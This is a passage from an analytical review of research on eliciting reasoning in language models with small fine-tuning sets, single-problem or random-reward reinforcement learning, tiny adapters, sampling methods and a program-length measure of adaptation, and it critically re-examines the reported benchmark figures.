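Ye and colleagues also trained models on five versions of the same 500 problems, graded by the quality of the solutions. Scores rose with each grade. But models trained on the two lowest grades answered in about 230 and 445 tokens on average, while those trained on the top three wrote about 5,000, so much of what the paper calls quality may be length. Harder problems also raised scores: when DeepSeek R1 wrote all the solutions, a model trained on 500 AIME problems scored 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on 500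 easy problems.

### s1's thousand questions

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics but also in olympiad science, law and logic. They compiled two small sets themselves, one from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability and one from brain-teasers for trading interviews. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model generated a long solution to each question.

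They then removed questions with formatting faults and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. To fill most of the final set, they repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with longer solutions. The final 1,000 questions span 50 fields. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

The 1,000 solutions didn't have to be correct, and the grader judged only 53.6% of them to be right. A model that improves at mathematics by studying such error-prone solutions is probably learning how to approach a problem, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

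To test their selection, they also trained on 1,000 random questions, on 1,000 spread evenly across fields, and on everything:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread across fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that training on the full set of 59,000 questions offers no substantial gain. But on AIME, their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't rule out a large gain from more data. The evidence is stronger on MATH500, where the untuned model scored 84.0. Even the random thousand questions produced most of the available improvement, and 58,000 more added nothing.

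### Making the model think for longer

The best-known part of s1 is a technique applied after training, which Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing. To shorten the model's thinking, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

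The headline scores combine this trick with the fine-tuning. Converting the percentages into numbers of questions separates the two:

| Test | Untuned | After fine-tuning | With budget forcing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 420 | 463 | 465 |
| GPQA (198 questions) | 97 | 112 | 118 |

Fine-tuning clearly accounts for most of the improvement. The two extra AIME problems are also a best case, because 17 was the highest score among five settings, all tried on the same 30 problems. Gains flattened after six insertions of "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into loops.

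*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that nearly all of the upward curve came from the short end, where the software interrupts the model early and it does badly. Adding "Wait" gave erratic results, with a fourth insertion raising s1's score and a fifth lowering it. Muennighoff and colleagues had themselves noticed that longer thinking isn't always better. When they sampled solutions repeatedly until one came in under a length limit, tighter limits gave higher scores, perhaps because short solutions often started on the right track.

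They also had the untuned model answer each question up to 64 times and took a majority vote, but it still did not match the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore improved the model in a way that repeated attempts did not, although a vote only helps when the right answer is already the most common one.

### Size and generation of the starting model

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the same 800 examples. On AIME 2024, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.5%, the 32-billion model 63.3% and the 72-billion model 68.3%. On the easier MATH500, the two largest models scored about the same (95.6% and 94.8%).

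This shows that larger models score higher after the same small amount of fine-tuning, but showing that they need fewer examples requires varying the number of examples. Ye and colleagues did this at only one size, 32 billion parameters. The model scored 57.5 with 400 examples, 63.3 with 800, about 64 with 1,200 and 69.6 with 2,000. This is a slow rise, although they describe it as an early plateau. The score rose even though each larger set added solutions they had ranked lower. Some of the rise may come from extra training, because every run made 15 passes through its data, so the run with 2,000 examples made five times as many weight updates as the run with 400.

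Together, the two experiments suggest that the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well with 800 examples as the 32-billion one would with 1,200 to 2,000. Making the model 2.25 times as large therefore cut the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5. The exponents from the translation and summarisation experiments would give a factor of 7 to 17. The test had only 30 problems, so the two estimates may not conflict, but LIMO's results don't support the larger reduction.

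The model's generation mattered far more than this last doubling of size. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but is older. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, it scored 9.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3 for the newer model, and 65.2 on MATH500, compared with 95.6. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to better pretraining data, but they can't attribute all of it to that, because the developer's own post-training would also have changed between generations.

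### The data behind the small sets

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples are enough because the trillions of tokens used in pretraining already contain large amounts of reasoning. In their view, fine-tuning "just activates" an existing ability, and they draw a parallel with LIMA.

A small fine-tuning set may be enough partly because pretraining corpora now contain many more worked solutions, including some written by other models. This would be consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that the ability comes from pretraining, but it would mean that developers had moved part of the teaching from fine-tuning to pretraining. We could then infer little from the size of the fine-tuning set about how much teaching the ability took in total, or about what a model could do if it were pretrained only on ordinary text.

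LIMO and s1 give little information about that hidden data. The s1 paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. LIMO describes Qwen2.5's data as better than its predecessor's, particularly in mathematics and code, without giving amounts. It does state that Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning in Llama 3, but this would be about a quarter of Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens, which seems implausibly high.

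The LIMO hypothesis holds that a few well-chosen demonstrations are enough when a model has "comprehensively encoded" the knowledge it needs. This is hard to test because Ye and colleagues have no separate measure of how complete a model's knowledge is. Under the hypothesis, Qwen1.5's failure means that its knowledge was incomplete and Qwen2.5's success means that its knowledge was complete, so either result would have fit.

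The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is an assistant rather than a base model, so the total also includes whatever mathematics data its developers used in post-training. The earlier training data is easier to see in *Hint Tuning* (2026), which reports that performance levels off beyond about 1,000 examples. Its experiment on the number of examples starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on about 800,000 solutions from R1. On AIME 2024, that model scored 50.0 after 200 more examples and 46.7 after 800, a difference of one problem.

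Each worked solution came from a model that its developer had spent heavily to train in reasoning. The Gemini model that wrote s1's examples solved 18 AIME problems, and s1 solved 17. Any estimate of what reasoning costs to produce should therefore take the teacher's training into account. That training matters less to the question of whether the student already had the ability, since a thousand solutions can't contain much of what the teacher knows about mathematics.

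Qwen's hidden pretraining data could also include AIME 2024 questions. Both groups removed test questions from their own training sets but couldn't remove them from Qwen's data, and memorised test questions became a serious worry in later work on reinforcement learning. GAIR-NLP's code repository, *LIMO* (2025), gives a cleaner figure. The first version of LIMO scored 44.6 on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5.

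### A million reasoning traces

Some researchers kept enlarging their datasets while others shrank them. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), including Muennighoff, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build datasets of long solutions, which they call reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model less than a quarter the size of the one behind LIMO and s1, and usually compared methods using 31,600 examples each.

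Some of their results agree with the smaller studies. Choosing harder questions, or questions that draw longer answers, raised average scores in mathematics and code by 4 to 6 points over random choice. Removing incorrect answers didn't help, as s1's results would suggest, since about half the answers in its training set were wrong. More varied questions helped little. Two good sources of code questions beat a mixture of sixteen by about 5 points, and asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding more questions. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, although it scores lower than DeepSeek R1 on many of the tests.

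But performance also rose with the number of examples all the way from 316 to 31,600, clearly in mathematics and code and less so in science. A better recipe lifted the whole curve without flattening it. The team therefore kept going, and these are the scores for successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
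| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The recipe changed along with the size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The last step added only a fifth more examples but gained nearly 15 points on AIME 2025. Guha and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO's examples and on s1.1, a version of the s1 set with new solutions, and it did better with OpenThoughts3 than with either. They leave open whether the gains would stop once the student got close to its teacher.

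The large sets make it possible to ask the question about model size again, this time with very different amounts of data. Bespoke Labs' 17,000 traces and DeepSeek's 800,000 each went into models of two sizes. Guha and colleagues report the AIME 2024 scores for the smaller models, and Muennighoff and colleagues those for the larger ones:

| Parameters | 17,000 examples | 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
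| 7 billion | 14.3 | 51.3 |
| 32 billion | 63.3 | 72.6 |

The smaller model gained 37 points from the larger set, while the bigger model gained 9. The bigger model with 17,000 examples also did better than the smaller one with 800,000. This is probably the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that a larger model needs fewer examples, and it's much stronger than LIMO's comparison, which used a fixed 800 examples. Different groups built the two datasets and ran the tests, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

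The 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts3 scored 69.0 on AIME 2024, and the 72-billion-parameter model trained on LIMO's 800 examples scored 68.3. The smaller model had 850,000 mathematics examples, about a thousand times as many. The exponents for translation and summarisation would predict that it needs between about 290 and 3,200 times as many examples as the larger model, so they are about right here, unlike in LIMO's own results. The agreement may be luck, because nobody knows whether the smaller model needed all 850,000.

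### How the 2025 scores have aged

LIMO and s1 both beat o1-preview's score of 44.6 on AIME 2024. But R1 had already reached 79.8 when they appeared, and the comparison with o1-preview is now dated. Amazon's 2026 recipe, with its nine million examples, reached 90.8 on a 2025 mathematics competition. Developers of current open models use more than a thousand examples and continue training after supervised fine-tuning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how LG trained its EXAONE 4.0 models on chat and long reasoning together, then added stages that rewarded answers for being correct and brief.

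The finding that small training sets can be enough has held up better than the scores. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, cites several studies in which fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to bring out reasoning, and one extreme case that used 10. Researchers have also begun to separate the number of examples from the amount of training on them. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims that repeating the same long solutions helps more than adding new ones. Its experiments start from true base models in the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, which rules out effects from hidden post-training, but not from hidden pretraining data.

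The survey also reports that solutions can be too long or too short, and that the best length falls as models become more capable. In the 2025 selections, length made up 30% of LIMO's score and longer solutions were favored in s1's sampling. A stronger model might do better with less weight on length. Even in 2025, length alone was a poor guide. When Muennighoff and colleagues used the 1,000 questions with the longest solutions, the model did worse overall than with their own selection.

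## Reinforcement learning with one problem or a handful of parameters

LIMO and s1 were trained on worked solutions from stronger models, so they could have learned a method as well as a format. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses no such solutions, because the model learns only from its own attempts, which a program marks right or wrong.

Suppose the model writes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. Those two get a mark of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. The training algorithm subtracts the average, which leaves +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones, and then moves the weights in the direction

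$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla \ln p(\text{attempt}_i\mid\text{problem})$$

Here $r_i$ is an attempt's mark, $\bar r$ is the average mark, and $\nabla \ln p$ is the change in the weights that makes that attempt more probable. Right attempts become more likely and wrong ones less likely. The model then writes new attempts with the updated weights, and the cycle repeats. The most common algorithm, GRPO, also rescales the marks and clips the update, meaning it limits how far one round can push a token's probability.

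If all eight attempts are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the marks, so this kind of training can't start on a problem the model never solves. A mark also carries at most one bit of information, far less than a page of worked solution. Both facts make reinforcement learning a better test of the superficial alignment hypothesis than supervised fine-tuning is.

### One problem, two million attempts

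In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training set to a single problem, which they repeated to fill every batch. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters from Alibaba's family of mathematics models.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
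|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The problem in the second row is about geometry. Another problem, which worked nearly as well, is to find a wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail depends on its area and the cube of the speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. So training rewarded a slightly wrong answer to a problem the model could already solve, and it's hard to see what mathematics the model could have learned from that.

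The model also mastered its one problem within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps afterwards. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

Much of the gain in Wang and colleagues' main experiment probably came from fixing faults in the model's output, though. On one test question, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. The researchers acknowledge that fixing such faults accounts for a large part of the improvement from some single problems and from the full set. They also trained the model without rewards, keeping only the entropy term, a part of the algorithm that encourages varied output. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4 on MATH500, a gain of 27 points, compared with 38 with rewards.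 The 7-billion-parameter version gained only 6 points from the entropy term alone, compared with 28 from the full set of problems, so rewards mattered much more there.

Training on a single problem still took a lot of computing. The model wrote 1,024 attempts per step, or nearly two million over the 1,860 steps of the best run on the wind problem. The experiment shows that a few problems can be enough, but it provides little evidence about whether a small amount of computing can be. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the version of each model that did best on the tests.

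### Marks that ignore the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and broke the link between the mark and the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4 on MATH500 before training, with five kinds of mark:

| An attempt gets a 1 if | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
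| it matches a plausible wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | +21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before this training, the model wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and predicted the program's output without being able to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with coin-flip rewards, more than 95% of the answers contained code.

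If the habit explains the gain, inducing it without training should also raise the score. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised it by 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random marks. The same opening sentence cut the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2, because that model did not have the habit.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most. Without clipping, random rewards push each kind of answer up as often as down on average. When they switched clipping off, the gains didn't reliably appear, though some runs improved or got worse by chance.

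With correct marks, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell, while it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues think it was learning "real knowledge" at that stage. Slower elicitation could also explain this improvement, but the result does show that random marks don't reproduce all the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Qwen's head start

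The effect mostly disappears outside the Qwen family. OLMo 2 models stayed roughly where they started with random or incorrect rewards, and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. Training on Wang and colleagues' single problem raised the average score of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by only 1.5 points, and training on the full 1,209 problems raised it by only 2.3. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-problem method on a range of models, it usually failed on those outside the Qwen family.

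One explanation is that Alibaba's pretraining data contained the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen models. The second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain, because the model could also have started getting the question right by learning a better method.

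Shao and colleagues' own results contain some evidence of memorisation. On AIME 2024, rewarding the model by coin flip and rewarding wrong answers each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewards that didn't depend on the answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. In one example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the square root of 117 to 15 decimal places without a calculator and got the first 14 right. But its accuracy held up when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which wouldn't have happened if it had only memorised the answers. They suspect that it saw many solutions containing code during pretraining.

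*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, replies that its training problems don't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This only partly addresses the worry about contamination, because that worry is mainly about the test questions and Alibaba's list may be incomplete.

If training on random rewards brings out answers that the model memorised in pretraining, the result is still consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the content came from pretraining. But the higher score would no longer be evidence of a reasoning ability, and we couldn't use it to predict how the model would do on a new problem.

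### Thirteen trained numbers

A different way to limit what training can teach is to limit how much of the model it can change. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to frozen weights, still needs about 3 million trained numbers at its smallest setting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a version called TinyLoRA that can shrink to a single number. It changes each weight matrix $W$ to

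$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the frozen matrix and describe its two strongest directions. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which every layer can share. So the update can only recombine, in a few fixed ways, directions that pretraining had already made important.

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 64.6 to 74.6. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 78.2. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training the 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

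A 26-byte update is too small to store much mathematical knowledge, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning. The researchers propose that this is because a supervised model has to learn to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends on what matters for getting the answer right.

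Their headline result is less certain than the MATH500 one. They write that training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. But their results table lists 88.2% for that model before training and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If the table is right, the gain on GSM8K was less than 4 points. The table's scores for untrained and fully trained models also come from another study, so some of the differences could be due to how each group ran its tests.

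Qwen models had an advantage here too, needing about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Small updates recovered a smaller share of the gain from full training when that gain was larger. Full training raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math by 22 points and that of the general model by 15. Training only 196 parameters recovered 29% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math and 87% for the general model.

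### What the base model solves in 128 attempts

None of these experiments shows directly what the base model could do before training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this by letting the base model try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then for one problem

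$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and the base model solves A in 10% of its attempts and B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% but makes the model vary its approach so little that it never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
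| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

On an ordinary test, with one attempt per problem, the trained model looks far more capable than the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model still solves only half.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models were ahead when given few attempts, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. Longer training raised the trained model's score at one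 attempt but lowered it at 256.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the attempts that reached the right answer on the hardest problems. At least one of the base model's attempts contained a valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems. That is reassuring for those problems, though the sample is small. Luck is less of a concern for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

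By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had given supervised training on R1's solutions scored clearly higher than the base model at every number of attempts. This matters for interpreting the results of LIMO and s1, because it suggests that long worked solutions can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones, at least when there are hundreds of thousands of them.

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts arguably already has the ability, since the solution must have come from pretraining. For a user it doesn't, because someone still has to find the right attempt among 127 wrong ones. A model that picks the right approach straight away has therefore gained something, even if every step of that approach was already available to it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this gain in its subtitle as "a few decisions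 the base model would not make". As in the token-shift test, a few decisions can determine whether an answer is right.

### Changing only the sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to find the good attempts using only the base model's probabilities, without training or an answer key. If reinforcement learning mainly makes probable answers more probable, sampling could do that directly. They draw a whole answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1, instead of with its ordinary probability $p(x)$.

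This differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, because temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening each token picks the second opening 84% of the time because its combined probability is 0.6. Sharpening whole answers picks the first opening 61% of the time because it leads to the most probable answer. In reasoning, sharpening whole answers helps a model avoid openings that seem promising but lead only to many unlikely answers.

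Computing $p(x)^{\alpha}$ for every possible answer is impossible, so the procedure approximates it. The model writes a stretch of text, the software picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. The software then keeps the old or the new version at random, with odds that favour the more probable one. It repeats the rewrite and the choice many times before moving on to the next stretch.

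Karan and Du report that their sampling method, which changes no weights and so can't teach the model anything, nearly matched GRPO on MATH500. It could do better than GRPO on tests unlike the mathematics used in training, such as writing code and general conversation. It also kept the variety that reinforcement learning loses, so it did much better than the GRPO-trained model when both had several attempts.

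This is some of the best evidence that these particular gains were elicitation. However, two of the three models were Qwen models, which may have memorised some solutions. A model gives memorised solutions a very high probability, so sharpening would bring them out as efficiently as good reasoning. Sharpening also takes much more computation per answer.

### Longer runs and the laboratories' budgets

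Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Shao and colleagues limit their interpretation to the computing budgets of open post-training projects. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues in its title, and claims that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model.

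That could plausibly happen. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. At eight attempts per training round, its first success would take about 125,000 rounds, so training directly on that problem would fail in practice. But if practice on easier problems first raised its success rate to one in a hundred, the first success would take about a dozen rounds, and ordinary training could raise the rate from there. A pass@k test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly have classed the problem as beyond the base model. Whether the trained model's ability counts as new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the test allows, and there is no natural limit to choose.

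Yue and colleagues call large-scale reinforcement learning the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and developers have kept spending heavily on it. This spending is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning does more than change the format of a model's answers, because reinforcement learning would justify a large budget even if it added no new ability. A developer who trains a model once to succeed on its first attempt saves the cost of generating and checking 128 attempts every time someone uses it.

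A better test would compare the finished model's score at one attempt with its base model's score at many. Developers have begun to publish the base-model scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, measures performance on hard problems with pass@k over many attempts, because base models make formatting errors and vary a lot between attempts. It notes that NVIDIA reports pass@32 on AIME 2024 for the base version of its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. According to the report, that model and a recent Qwen base model can solve difficult tasks without any examples in the prompt, even if rarely.

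These base models are not a clean baseline, though. The AliceAI report finds pass@k especially informative "after the reasoning stage", so its developers had apparently trained the model for reasoning before calling it a base model. If it does well over many attempts, that may be because of this reasoning training rather than what it learned from ordinary text.

### Does a larger model need less?

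For the number of trained parameters, the answer seems to be yes. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models came within 95% of their fully trained performance with fewer trained numbers, and not only with a smaller fraction of their weights. From their scores on six tests, this is the share of the gain from full training that small updates recovered:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
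|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | 29% | 66% |
| 49 to 63 | 47% | 62% |
| 196 to 252 | 80% | 87% |
| 392 to 504 | 88% | 95% |

This matches the older finding that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension, and it's a better comparison because the models come from one family and one generation. Extrapolating to models with trillions of parameters, Morris and colleagues expect that developers could adapt them to many tasks with "just a handful of parameters", though their evidence covers only mathematics.

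The number of problems needed shows no such trend. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math did about as well with one problem as with 1,209. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 40.2 with one problem and 42.8 with 1,209, and needed four problems to come close (42.5). This comparison covers only two sizes, with slightly different choices of problem, so it can't establish that larger models need more problems, but it doesn't support the idea that they need fewer. Since the smaller model needed only one problem, the larger one could not have needed fewer.

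Shao and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from random marks and gained it later in training. They suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining, which such marks can bring out. None of these experiments measured how much computing each model size needs to reach a given score, which matters most to a developer paying for two million attempts at one problem.

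## Measuring adaptation in bits: task complexity

Thirteen trained numbers, one mathematics problem, three examples in a prompt and a thousand worked answers are all small amounts of help, but nobody could say which was smallest because they come in different units. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring them all by the length of a computer program in bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte.

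### The shortest program for school arithmetic

In their definition, a task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs and a scoring function $S$. For school arithmetic, the inputs are word problems, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and $S$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over problems drawn from the distribution:

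$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

The average has to cover the whole distribution, because otherwise a program could score well by looking up the answers. A table of answers to the about 1,300 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, would fit in a few kilobytes and score 100% on that test but be useless on a new problem.

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

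$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$C(T_{90\%})$ is the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of school word problems. The program must contain everything needed to understand English, plan the steps and calculate, so it is presumably very long. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program when it can also read a model's weights, $\theta$, which don't count toward its length. With a good enough model, the program may need only a few lines that load the model and give it the question.

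A model is $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that some program of at most $b$ bits can use the model to score $\delta$ on the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this definition to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis without the terms "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". In their version, many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to them with a relatively small $b$ and a relatively high $\delta$.

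These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, to tasks with many inputs and imperfect answers. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the main drawback is that no procedure can compute the value for every task, so the researchers built programs and measured them. If a 4,000-bit program solves 70% of the problems, the complexity at 70% is at most 4,000 bits. Every figure in the study is an upper bound like this one, because there may be a shorter program, perhaps of 500 bits, that nobody has found.

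### Compressing data, adapters and prompts

The shortest programs use arithmetic coding, which compresses text using a model's own predictions. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's part, divides that among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the final interval has a width of 1/8, and three binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text from that number.

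Apart from a tiny overhead, the compressed length is

$$\text{bits} = -\sum_{t}\log_2 p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The number of bits needed to store a text using a model is the model's cross-entropy loss on that text, summed over tokens instead of averaged, and converted from nats to bits. A loss of 1.39 nats per token is 2 bits per token. A text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits to store, and examples that resemble the model's pretraining data add little to a program's length.

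The researchers built programs in three ways, matching the kinds of evidence that people had cited for the hypothesis:

- Data programs contain compressed training examples. The program decodes a batch using the model, trains the model on it, decodes the next batch with the updated model and so on, and then answers the questions. The researchers tried from 8 to 32,768 examples, as well as the full training sets.
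- Adapter programs contain the finished weights of a LoRA adapter, at 16 bits per trained number. One variant also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.
- Prompt programs contain a compressed prompt with worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task.

The Python script also adds to the length, at 3,704 bits for a prompt program. The code of the software libraries it uses doesn't count, and neither does the work of producing the program, so an adapter trained on 395,000 examples adds only the size of its weights.

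Running time doesn't count toward program length either, so LIMA's repeated passes through its data would add nothing. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on one problem involved two million attempts, but it would count only as a script, a sentence or two of mathematics and an answer. By this measure it may be among the smallest adaptations anyone has tried, although it used a great deal of computing.

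### Half a kilobyte, 151 kilobytes and six gigabytes

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey simple rules such as using only lowercase letters. With minimal prompts, the pretrained models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

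A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs on the curves are prompt programs. If this is one of them, its script takes 3,704 bits, leaving 654 for the compressed prompt. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. If that program was also a prompt, its text took 288 bits, the size of 36 characters of plain text. Prompts this short can't teach a model arithmetic or French, but they can show it what kind of answer to give. These two results are strong evidence that the models mostly lacked that guidance.

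A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%. The last 6 points took about 275 times as many bits as the first program.

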